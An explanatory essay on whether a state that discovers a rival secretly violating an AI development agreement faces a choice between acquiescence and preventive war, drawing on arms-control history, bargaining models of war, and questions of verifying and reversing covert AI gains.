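# Preventive War After a Rival Is Caught Cheating on an AI Agreement

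## The problem of a violation discovered too late

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. In the familiar cases, the rival grows stronger openly, through population, industry or arms. Secret cheating on an arms agreement can create the same situation more abruptly. Two rivals agree to limit some capability, one secretly keeps building it, and the other finds out only when it can no longer match the resulting advantage in time. According to a simple argument, the deceived state must then either accept the new balance of power or attack.

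The agreement discussed here is between great powers and limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The violator is the state that secretly breaks the agreement, and the injured state is the one that kept it and then discovers the breach. The covert program is the violator's hidden AI development beyond the agreed limits.

### What an agreement could limit, and what a violator could hide

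To train an AI model, developers use thousands of specialized chips in a data center to process enormous quantities of text, images or other material. The chips adjust a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Once training ends, the weights are for practical purposes the model, and anyone who has the file and enough chips to run it can use whatever capabilities the model gained in training. Training a leading model takes a large data center and a great deal of money, but the finished weights can be copied onto a storage device.

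*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study by Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how the governments of the United States and China might check on each other's AI training. One limit it considers is a cap on the total computation used in a training run. Scher and Thiergart think a rule against dangerous AI itself would serve the purpose better, but the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support one, and the size of a training run is a rough proxy for the risk.

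To verify a cap on computation, inspectors must locate the chips before they can check what the chips are doing. Each party could declare its stock, admit inspectors to count it, and accept cameras that show whether any chips leave the building. The narrow supply chain for advanced AI chips makes them easier to track. Research is harder to limit. Better methods let the same chips accomplish more, so a fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time, and Scher and Thiergart count this algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. Verifying a ban on particular lines of research would have to rely on information from people. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well against many kinds of violation, including those in how a laboratory does its development.

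A covert program could take several forms. The crudest is a secret data center full of smuggled chips. A subtler violator would use distributed training, spreading one training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each so that no single site looks capable of the forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart expect cheaters to do this because an agreement would make large sites conspicuous. That is one reason they would rather track chips than search for hidden buildings. A violator could also cheat inside a declared data center by falsifying records of what the chips did, or let inspectors test one model while it uses another.

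Scher and Thiergart still think states could verify many agreements of this kind, given strong political will and some access for inspectors. But most of the methods they describe need years of research before anyone could use them. An agreement signed in a hurry would start with cruder methods, so its drafters would have to take the risk of late discovery seriously.

### Where diplomacy stands

No agreement now in force between the great powers limits AI development. The United States and China have come closest to the subject in the autumn of 2026, and what they have agreed is of a different kind. After President Trump received President Xi in Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, together with a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both points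 from the Chinese side. It remained unclear which incidents would warrant a message, or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out. ("Superintelligence" in these announcements is simply the Trump administration's preferred word for AI.)

In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments' dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A fuller version of the story on ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), added that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), also on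 ChinaTechNews, noted that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent stressed that the competition for supremacy in AI would not affect the accord (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The accord restricts how the two states use AI but does not limit how much of it they can build. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips through its own export controls, which Beijing never accepted as part of a bargain. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

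Some of the companies have gone further than the governments, though their promises do not bind any state. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September that they were slowing their own development. Analysts who spoke to ABC News thought the United States and China were unlikely to cooperate substantially anytime soon, because both regard AI as a main field of economic and military competition. Catching a violator too late is therefore a hypothetical case, and evidence on it has to come from theory and from older kinds of arms control.

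### "After Detection—What?"

Arms control specialists have known about this problem since the Cold War. In 1960 the strategist Fred Iklé wrote a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on what happens after one party to an agreement catches the other cheating. "After Detection—What?", his January 1961 article in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, returned to the subject. At the time, most of the debate over a proposed nuclear test ban was about whether seismographs and inspectors could detect a secret explosion. Iklé thought this was half of the problem. A government that is considering cheating asks both how likely it is to be caught and what will happen to it if it is. If it believes it can discourage, dodge or absorb the other side's response, even very good detection will not deter it.

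Iklé's 1960 memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* sorts the consequences for a detected violator into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and military and political measures that go beyond restoring it.

Iklé doubted that world opinion would quickly turn into anything that hurt the violator, and he thought that the public forgets too soon. He considered the injured country's political reaction, which might include economic sanctions, somewhat more useful, though more so against a cautious violator than an adventurous one. He also foresaw that the injured government might hold back to protect other long-term policies that a quarrel over a past evasion could endanger. This account of the *Foreign Affairs* article relies on the summary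 by the defense analyst Roberts (2001) in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* Roberts adds that Iklé did not think political and economic sanctions viable without military ones behind them.

The remaining two kinds of measure are military. A restorative measure puts the injured state back where it would have been had it never signed. For example, if the violator has resumed testing, the injured state resumes testing too. Iklé saw a weakness in this as a deterrent, because the violator may expect cheating to leave it no worse off if it is caught and better off if it is not. He summed up this attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even."

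Suppose a violator gains an amount G if its cheating escapes notice, and the chance of detection is p. If detection merely returns both sides to the starting point, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − p) × G, which is positive unless detection is certain. At a 90 percent chance of detection, the expected gain is a tenth of G. If the violator also suffers a penalty L when caught, the expected gain becomes negative once p × L exceeds (1 − p) × G. The penalty must therefore exceed one ninth of G at 90 percent detection, and G itself at 50 percent.

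Iklé's fourth kind of consequence supplies the penalty. He argued that a proven violation should remove the injured state's doubts about its rival's hostile intentions. The injured state should then stop basing its policy on negotiated restraint and arm beyond the earlier level, so that the violator risks a long-term reversal of its military fortunes. Its public would have to make what he called a "double sacrifice," paying more for defense and accepting the risks of a sharper arms competition. He doubted that democracies would do this. As Roberts describes it, even this most severe response consists of rearmament meant to deter. Iklé's scheme assumes that the injured state still has time to rearm.

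### Matching as the usual means of enforcement

Matching means answering a violation by building the same capability oneself. It corresponds to Iklé's restorative measures, and agreements between equals depend on it largely because there is no better remedy, since no court can compel a great power. Forty years later, Roberts listed many institutions that Iklé had not foreseen, among them standing commissions for disputed cases, international inspectorates, and a UN Security Council that serves as the last resort under several treaties. These had some effect against Iraq and North Korea. The Security Council would be of little use between the United States and China because each holds a veto.

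A state can match a violation without a third party. Each state keeps the factories, specialists and knowledge it would need to resume the competition, and each knows that the other has kept them too. A violator can then hope for at most a temporary lead, followed by the open race that it signed the agreement to avoid. Iklé's coin toss therefore needs a qualification, because a cheater that loses the toss breaks even only if it values the agreement no more than having none. If it preferred the agreement because the race is expensive or dangerous, the agreement's collapse is a loss, and matching carries some penalty.

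A violation is discovered too late when the time left before the violator can use its gain is shorter than the time the injured state needs to match it. Suppose that a covert program takes 24 months from its start to produce a usable advantage, and that the injured state, once alerted, would need ten months to build the same thing. If it discovers the program by month 14, it can draw level by the time the advantage becomes usable. If it discovers the program in month 18, the violator will be the only one with the new capability for four months. Even a young program can be discovered too late if the injured state has let its own capacity run down.

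During the Cold War, Roberts writes, American officials had to distinguish militarily significant Soviet cheating from cheating that cast doubt on Soviet leaders' word but left American security much as it was. A violation discovered late raises the question of war only if it is militarily significant.

If the injured state neither matches the violator's gain nor uses force, it acquiesces. It lets the violator keep the gain and accepts the terms the violator can now obtain with its new power. Those terms might be mild, such as a worse bargain in a trade dispute, or they might limit the injured state's independence. Their severity depends on how much the gain would help the violator in a conflict.

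### Preventive war and its neighbors

A state starts a preventive war because it expects that if it waits, it will have to fight on worse terms or make concessions. Thucydides gave the classic example when he traced the Peloponnesian War, which began in 431 BC, to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta.

A state starts a preemptive war to gain the advantage of striking first when it believes its rival is about to attack. The textbook case is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egypt massed troops in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. Governments tend to blur the distinction between preemptive and preventive war because preemption is easier to defend in law and to the public. The 2002 U.S. National Security Strategy used "preemption" for attacks on threats that were not yet imminent. A covert AI program gives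 grounds for preemption only if the violator seems ready to attack with what it has built, and otherwise the case for force is preventive.

Sabotage short of war targets the same capability with less violence, and the saboteur usually hopes the victim will not respond with military force. In July 1916 German agents blew up a munitions depot at Black Tom in New York harbor to keep the shells from reaching Germany's enemies. The United States stayed neutral until the following April. An open but limited air strike on a data center is harder to classify. Its purpose would be preventive, but whether it starts a war depends largely on how the violator responds.

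An injured state, angry at the deception, may well want to strike the violator simply to punish it for what it has already done. In April 1986, for example, American aircraft bombed targets in Tripoli and Benghazi in retaliation for a bombing at a West Berlin discotheque that the United States attributed to Libya. The raid may also have been meant as a warning, but its rationale did not depend on any shift in the balance of power between the two countries. A punitive strike that leaves the covert program intact does nothing about the violator's gain.

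### The argument in five premises

The claim that the injured state must choose between acquiescence and war can now take an exact form.

1. Discovery comes too late for matching.
2. The gain is irreversible: the violator cannot hand it back, or cannot prove that it has handed it back.
3. The resulting power shift is large compared with the cost of war.
4. The violator cannot credibly promise not to exploit its gain.
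5. Force would undo or halt the shift.

Therefore the injured state must acquiesce or attack.

The first two premises rule out the ordinary remedies. If the injured state could still match the violator's gain, it would do so and let the agreement lapse. If the violator could return the gain and prove it, for instance by destroying every copy of a set of weights and satisfying inspectors that it had done so, the injured state could demand that as a condition of peace. The argument leaves out sanctions and protests because it assumes that they can punish the violator but cannot take the gain away.

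The power shift in the third premise, written Δ, is the change in what each state could expect to win by fighting. If the injured state could expect to win half of what is in dispute by fighting today, but only a fifth by fighting after the violator's gain becomes usable, Δ is 0.3. This shift is the motive for war. If it is small, the injured state loses little by acquiescing and has no good reason to fight. The fourth premise rules out a bargain in which the violator keeps its gain but promises to leave the old terms in place. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

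If any of the first four premises is false, the injured state has some option better than the stark choice, but if the fifth is false, its position gets worse, because an attack would bring the damage of war without removing the violator's advantage. The fifth premise holds only if there is a window for force, a period after discovery when an attack could still stop the gain from becoming usable power. The argument therefore applies only when the violation is discovered too late for the injured state to match the gain but early enough for it to strike.

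## Why an expected power shift can lead to war

Two of the five premises, the large power shift and the promise nobody can rely on, come from a theory that treats war as a failure of bargaining. War destroys things both sides value, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting. The theory is meant to explain why they do not reach one.

### The puzzle of costly war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) illustrates the puzzle with two parties dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps its share. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each party. Both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, so one party's share can be anywhere between $30 and $70. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists because a fight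 would waste $40 that the parties could otherwise share.

Unequal strength shifts the range of bargains that both parties prefer to fighting, but does not eliminate it. If one party had an 80 percent chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to it and nothing to its opponent, and both would prefer a split that gave the stronger party anything between $60 and $100. The weaker party gets a poor bargain, but it still has no reason to fight. This result assumes that neither party likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the stakes finely enough. Fearon argues that, given those assumptions, neither a state's expected gain from fighting nor the lack of a world government to stop it explains much about why war happens. An explanation has to show why the two states could not find a bargain or could not keep one.

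### How bargaining fails

Fearon's first cause of war is private information. If two parties each feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. They could settle the disagreement by comparing their forces, but each has reasons to bluff or hide information. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japan could not correct them by announcing how good its troops were, because the Russians had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it meant to win might have ruined its plan.

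Fearon gives less weight to stakes that states cannot divide, such as the Spanish throne that France and Prussia disputed in 1870, because states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are not a separate cause of war. Fighting over such a prize is like a lottery that also destroys lives and property, and the two states could instead draw lots with the same odds. They don't, because the loser might refuse to give up the prize.

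That refusal is an example of a commitment problem, the cause that matters for preventive war. Fearon illustrates this with Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. In principle, Russia could have averted a preventive attack by promising to restrain itself in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, it would have had every reason to pursue a more aggressive policy there, and Austria would have had to accept it. Nobody could have enforced the promise, so there was little point in making it. The problem would have remained even if each government had understood the other's motives perfectly.

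Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. In the 1930s Britain was deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims and made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became less uncertain and more willing to fight. If uncertainty had been the only problem, reducing it should have made a settlement easier. A state that discovers a rival's covert AI program also learns a good deal about that rival, and may conclude that no settlement will last.

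### The condition for preventive war

A short model shows how large a power shift must be to make war worthwhile. Two states dispute something that yields benefits worth 1 in every period, forever. Both discount the future by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, so a benefit due next period counts for δ times as much as the same benefit today. The whole stream of benefits is then worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ = 0.9.

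The injured state would win a war with probability p if it fought now and p − Δ if it fought in any later period. War reduces its payoff by c, once, and the winner takes the whole stream permanently. In each period, the violator proposes a division, and the injured state either accepts it or goes to war.

After the shift, fighting would be worth (p − Δ)/(1 − δ) − c to the injured state. The violator has no reason to offer more than that, so peace will be worth the same amount to the injured state. A promise now to offer more later would not change this, because the violator would have no reason to keep it.

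In the present period the violator is still vulnerable and will pay for peace. But the most it can concede now is the whole of this period's yield, which is 1. The best that the injured state can expect from keeping the peace is therefore

1 + δ[(p − Δ)/(1 − δ) − c].

Fighting now is worth p/(1 − δ) − c. If we set this greater than the value of peace and collect terms, war follows when

δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + (1 − δ)c.

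The left side is the present value of what the injured state stands to lose through the shift. On the right, 1 − p is the most that the violator can add this period to what the injured state could expect to win by force, and (1 − δ)c is what the injured state saves by putting off the cost of war for one period. Fearon derives an equivalent condition, written in terms of the rising state's chances of winning. (The condition assumes that fighting would still be worth something after the shift. If it would not, the violator can simply take everything.)

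With δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 1, the left side is 9Δ and the right side is 0.6, so the injured state does better by fighting once Δ exceeds about 0.067. A fall in its chance of victory from 50 to 43 percent would be enough. If its chance fell to 20 percent, so that Δ was 0.3, fighting now would be worth 4. Peace would be worth at most 1.9, made up of 1 today and a later settlement worth 1, which counts as 0.9 today. But if war cost the injured state 4 instead of 1, no shift would make fighting the better choice, because the violator could give it as much as fighting is worth out of a single period's yield.

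The threshold of 0.067 is so low partly because the violator makes the offers and so keeps everything that the two states save by avoiding war. Powell's version of the condition instead uses the most that the violator could credibly leave to the injured state under any bargaining rules, given that the violator will never accept less than it could get by fighting. If war also costs the violator 1, it could secure 4 + 10Δ by force after the shift, which leaves at most 6 − 10Δ for the injured state. Adding this period's yield and discounting the rest, peace is worth at most 6.4 − 9Δ to the injured state today. That falls below 4, the value of fighting now, when Δ exceeds about 0.267, so a shift of 0.3 leads to war however the two states bargain. For shifts between 0.067 and 0.267, whether war occurs depends on how bargaining power is divided between them.

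In this model, the injured state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects the violator to attack. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained great leverage over the United States, which relied on oil, though it would not have invaded. Fewer competing sellers would have meant higher prices, a prediction that doesn't depend on any theory about Saddam Hussein's character.

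### Gradual and sudden shifts

Suppose the same fall from 0.5 to 0.2 happens in six equal steps of 0.05, one per period. No single step reaches the threshold, so the violator can avoid war in each period by offering the injured state just enough to make it willing to wait until the next one.

| Period | Injured state's chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Share of the yield that keeps the peace |
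|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 7 and after | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The violator pays heavily while it is growing and recovers the money once it is strong. If the whole shift comes in one step, it has only one period in which to pay, and to keep the peace it would have to hand over 3.1, more than three times what that period yields. The total change in power and the violator's wish to avoid war are the same in both cases.

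A violator might escape this limit by borrowing. After a sudden shift, it can expect nine tenths of the yield in every later period, which is worth 8.1 today, so a loan of 2.1 would let it pay the injured state in advance. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market to the standard model to account for such borrowing, and finds that the danger of war depends on both the terms of borrowing and the kind of power shift. Lenders would have to believe that a state that had just broken a major agreement would repay them, and the injured state would have to accept wealth as a substitute for security.

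Concessions can change the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands that he apparently thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad, and the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. In a model of Fearon's that Powell describes, the weaker state keeps giving way and never fights as long as each small piece of territory brings only a small change in military strength. War becomes possible when control of a particular place, such as a mountain pass, causes a jump in strength. Powell's own analysis suggests that the jump has to be fairly large.

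For AI, then, it matters whether military power grows smoothly as models improve or jumps when they pass some threshold. The length of a period also matters, since it represents the time the two states have to adjust their bargain before the balance changes again. If a covert program will produce usable power within a few months, the violator can offer the other state only a few months of benefits in exchange for what may be decades of worse terms.

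### A coming shift and a completed one

Now suppose that the injured state learns of the program only after the shift is complete. Its chance of winning is already 0.2, and waiting will not reduce it further. Fighting is worth 1. The violator offers a tenth of the yield in each period, a stream that is also worth 1, and the injured state accepts. The condition for war fails because Δ is now zero, which makes the left side zero, while the right side is still positive. The injured state does not fight, even though it has lost three quarters of the 0.4 per period that it could have insisted on before the shift.

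A state has a motive for preventive war only if some of the power shift is still to come, so the date of discovery matters in a way that the size of the violation does not. Suppose the injured state discovers the program after five sixths of the shift has happened. Its chance of winning has fallen to 0.25 and will fall to 0.2. Fighting now is worth 1.5, while peace could be worth as much as 1.9, so the violator can offer it enough to keep the peace. The remaining shift is small, and the injured state will also accept less than before. Its government may be much angrier than it would have been a year earlier, but its case for war is weaker.

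Most of the power shift may come after the violation. A violator may have trained its forbidden model but not yet used it to build weapons, break into its rival's networks or speed up its military research. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about AI, also mentions the possibility that a small lead in AI would compound into a much larger one. In that case, a state that had already lost ground could expect to lose more, and would have a motive to fight before it did. If it instead expected to catch up, the violator would face decline and might want to use its advantage while it lasted.

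Peace after a completed shift also requires both sides to know the new balance of power. A violator that armed in secret has private information about its strength and may have trouble convincing the injured state of it. If the injured state doubts that the secret program achieved much, it may reject the violator's new demands and fight. Powell adds another cause of war that doesn't depend on an expected shift. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but only by spending so heavily on arms that it would rather try to eliminate the threat. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the cost of permanent readiness might drive the United States to war or into "some form of dictatorial government." An injured state that reasoned this way after a completed shift would have to fight at worse odds than before the shift.

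### The theory applied to AI

Writers on AI have applied Fearon's theory mostly to an open race. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney considers a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all rivals and to keep that position. Delaney puts the chance of this above 50 percent if one country develops superintelligence alone. A government that breaks a treaty today risks losing trade and military partners, but one with a decisive advantage could ignore such penalties. Its rivals therefore could not rely on its earlier promises, and they might have a self-interested reason to attack first. Delaney calls this pre-emptive war, but it would be preventive if no attack on them were imminent.

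Delaney also points out that rivals would much prefer superintelligence to a nuclear war if its owner could guarantee to share the resulting wealth. In the model's terms, AI might greatly increase what there is to divide. But the new wealth would arrive along with the new power, after the violator had lost its reason to share.

Two readers of Delaney's essay were unconvinced. One put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent, mainly because few imaginable weapons would reliably stop a nuclear power from retaliating. This reader in effect argued that Δ would be small. The other expected advanced AI to look like a harmless commercial product while its military uses grew slowly. To governments, this would look more like the spread of computers through the armed forces than the invention of the atomic bomb, so Δ would come in small steps or rivals would overlook it. If either reader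 is right, the motive for preventive war is weak.

Both readers were discussing open development, and secret cheating makes gradual change less likely to help. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) raises a similar concern about pausing AI development. It argues that a lasting slowdown would reduce the danger of war, but that a temporary pause could make the following period more explosive, especially if some states kept working in secret. The model helps explain this, because each state in an open race sees the other's progress in small steps and can renegotiate as it goes. Under an agreement, the injured state sees no progress until it discovers the secret program, and by then the two states have lost the time in which they could have bargained over the change. A covert program can therefore turn a gradual shift into a sudden one, although any part of the shift that is complete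 by the time of discovery no longer gives a motive for war.

Cotton-Barratt shares Delaney's main worry, that very fast technological progress could let one state get so far ahead that nobody could punish it for breaking a commitment. States keep many of their commitments because they expect to deal with each other again and can punish a breach later. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers how the speed of progress would matter if the United States were the leader and China the rival. Progress that was too fast might catch China unawares, while progress that was too slow might give the United States no decisive advantage. Progress over months or years would probably leave China time to notice and respond, and preventive war is a real possibility in roughly that range.

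An expected power shift can lead to war even if the expectation is quite wrong, because the Δ in the condition for war is the shift that the injured state expects. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, but they think a rival that merely believed in one might be tempted to act. They also note that specialists disagree widely about how likely preventive war over AI would be.

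### Whether leaders reason like this

Leaders do not calculate with discount factors, and some go to war out of pride or confusion. Fearon accepts that such causes are important, but argues that we cannot tell how much they matter until we know what rational states would do in their place. He also offers an example that counts against his own theory of private information. If leaders were fully rational, an opponent's firmness in a crisis should sometimes make them less confident of winning a war, but he knew of no clear case in which this had happened.

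The political scientist Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the logic of preventive thinking as "better now than later" and notes that historians have found it in many decisions for war. It seldom seems to have been enough by itself to cause one. Fearon does not think that fear of Russia's growth alone produced the war of 1914, since German leaders apparently hoped at first that Russia would stay out, but the fear made them much more willing to risk war.

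*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that statistical tests are difficult because they must measure how leaders expected the balance of power to change, not just how it did change. *War Is in the Error Term* raises a deeper difficulty, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so predicting a particular war from them is like predicting a coin toss. On that view, a shift above the threshold makes war possible but not certain.

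Experiments can control what players expect. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested a two-stage version of the model with students at a Chinese university, who played for money. In each stage, a rising player offered a declining player part of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepted or fought. A fight cost each player 5 tokens and gave the winner all 20. In one version, the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 percent in the first stage to 30 percent in the second. Fighting in the first stage was worth 11 tokens on average, more than the 10 tokens the rising player could offer. In another version, the chance started at 70 percent, so fighting in the first stage was worth only 9 tokens on average and the rising player could offer enough to prevent it.

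A perfectly rational declining player would always fight at once when facing the larger shift and never need to when facing the smaller one. The students fought at once in 56.6 percent of rounds with the larger shift and 41.0 percent with the smaller one, so they responded to the incentive, but far less sharply than the theory predicts. The gap was wider when rising players offered all 10 tokens in the first stage, at 46.8 percent against 25.1 percent. Fewer students fought when they could exchange messages beforehand or played the same partner repeatedly. An earlier experiment by Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested the effect of how much players care about later rounds. Caring about the future usually helps people cooperate, but here it should make fighting more likely, because a patient player minds the coming losses more. According to Abbink and colleagues, Tingley's results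 supported that prediction.

Students playing for a few dollars are a weak guide to governments deciding on war. One difference is that a leader may escape the losses that the country suffers. Powell shows that a ruling faction can prefer war to a settlement that would be better for the country, if victory would improve the faction's chances of staying in power. Cotton-Barratt worries about leaders who hope that AI will let them rule without anyone's support, and about national pride, which could block compromises that would leave the population better off. Motives like these can cause a war even when the shift is well below the threshold, while others, such as caution or a horror of starting a war, can prevent one even when the shift is well above it.

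Abbink and colleagues also tested the commitment problem directly. In the ordinary game, rising players could announce what they would offer in the second stage, but they did not have to keep their word. The announcements had no detectable effect on whether declining players fought. Declining players had good reason to ignore them, because rising players who reached the second stage offered on average less than half a token. When the experimenters made the announced offers binding, the rate of immediate fighting fell from 56.6 to 44.3 percent. It might have fallen further if rising players had promised more. In 42 percent of those rounds, the rising player promised less, over the two stages together, than the declining player could expect to win by fighting.

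## When matching fails and which gains cannot be returned

The argument's first premise concerns timing and rests on three durations, all counted from the day the injured state discovers the covert program. Let r be the time until the violator can use its gain as power, m the time the injured state would need to match that gain, and s the time it would need before it could use force against the violator.

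If m is no longer than r, matching suffices, because the injured state has the same capability by the time the violator can use its own. It needs neither to acquiesce nor to attack. If s is shorter than r and r is shorter than m, the injured state can still attack before the violator can use its new capability, but it cannot match it in time. If r is shorter than both s and m, the violator has its new power before the injured state can match it or attack. The injured state then has no motive for preventive war, since only a coming power shift provides one and this shift is complete. The two states can only bargain over the new terms.

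### An example of each case

In the earlier example, a covert program needs 24 months to produce a usable advantage. The injured state would need ten months to match the program and three to prepare an attack on it. All of these figures are assumptions, not estimates.

| Month of discovery | r | m | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 10 | 3 | Matching suffices |
| 18 | 6 | 10 | 3 | There is a window for force |
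| 23 | 1 | 10 | 3 | The shift is complete before an attack is ready |

If the injured state discovers the program in month 14, it could attack but would not need to. If it discovers the program in month 18, it would match it four months too late. Preparing an attack would take three of the six months it has left, leaving its government three months to negotiate, gather evidence and decide. If it discovers the program in month 23, even an attack ordered that day would come two months too late.

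The injured state that is four months short only has to delay the violator's gain by four months, not erase it. Sabotage that set the program back that far would be enough, as would a halt that the violator accepted under inspection, because either would make r as long as m. A violator that fears an attack has some reason to agree to such a halt, though inspectors would have trouble confirming it if the program used hidden sites.

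Nobody has good estimates of these times for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions, including how long a state would need to make its own AI chips, build a data center or reach a given level of capability. Those times would make up most of m. Outsiders may find r harder to estimate, because the violator can do much of the work of turning a trained model into weapons in secret.

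m also depends on which state is the injured one. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took Colossus 2 two months would take Horinger alone more than two years. China could combine several centers, but it would probably still need longer to match a covert American program it discovered than the United States would need to match a Chinese one. Either state could shorten m by keeping computing capacity on standby.

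### What the violator could give back

The second premise is that the gain is irreversible, meaning that the violator either cannot give it back or cannot prove that it has. Nuclear arms control has an advantage here because the scarcest ingredient of a bomb is a physical material, which inspectors can weigh, seal and watch leave the country. In December 2015, as part of its nuclear agreement with six powers, Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. This lengthened the time Iran would have needed to make enough material for a bomb, although its engineers kept their knowledge of enrichment.

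Know-how can fade if nobody uses it. In the 2000s the United States had trouble making more of a classified material called Fogbank for one of its warheads, because it had kept few records and almost everyone who knew the process from the 1980s had left. But that loss took about two decades, which is too slow to help an injured state that can wait only six months.

A covert AI program leaves the violator with a mixture of things that behave like uranium and things that behave like know-how.

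| Gain | Can the violator surrender it? | Can inspectors confirm this? | Would sharing restore the balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | For known stocks, but hidden ones are harder | Yes, in hardware |
| Weights | Only by deleting every copy | No | Yes, if the injured state has the chips to run the model |
| Training methods | No | No | Mostly, if the disclosure is complete |
| Trained staff | No, though they can stop work | In part, through interviews | Slowly, through teaching |
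| Software vulnerabilities | Yes, by disclosing them | Each one, but not that the list is complete | Yes, once the injured state has made repairs |
| Weapon designs | No | No | In part, since both would then have the weapon |

Chips come closest to uranium, because handing one over shrinks the violator's stock and adds to the injured state's. The difficulty is undeclared chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, price 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, at about $500,000. At that price, $3 billion buys 96,000 of them, enough for 19 secret sites of 5,000 chips each. Even if the violator surrendered every chip, it could keep the model it had already trained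 on them.

If the violator deletes the weights, it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with tamper-resistant processors that would let each state verify how the other's chips are used. They point out that a violator would have to compromise many chips to get around limits on training, but perhaps only one to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. One of their safeguards is to pull one in every thousand finished devices for close examination. If a batch contains 1,000 compromised chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If the batch contains only one, the chance is 0.1 percent.

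The injured state should therefore assume that the violator has kept a copy of the weights. How much this matters depends on chips, because weights are useless without chips to run them. If the violator has surrendered its secret chips and accepted monitoring of the rest, it cannot use the model at scale, and the hidden copy mainly shortens the time it would need to start again. But some dangerous uses need very little computation. For example, a violator could run the model on a small cluster for a few weeks to search for flaws in one important piece of software.

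The violator could also give the injured state a copy of its model. That would reduce m to the time needed to install the model and learn to use it, so matching would succeed even though the violator had returned nothing. The injured state would want to be sure that it had received the violator's best model and that the violator had not trained hidden behavior into it. Both states would then have the AI that their agreement was supposed to prevent. They might accept this if they had signed to save money or avoid an arms race, but if they had signed because they feared losing control of such AI, sharing it would make that danger worse.

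A better training method can add as much to a model's capability as a large stock of chips. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. After the first stage of training, the two predicted text about equally well, but on a general index of capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for solving problems. A violator that had found a comparable improvement could return all its secret chips and still get more capability from the chips the agreement allows. For example, the draft agreement of Scher and colleagues permits monitored training runs of up to 10^24 operations, and the best model a state can train under that cap will improve as its methods improve.

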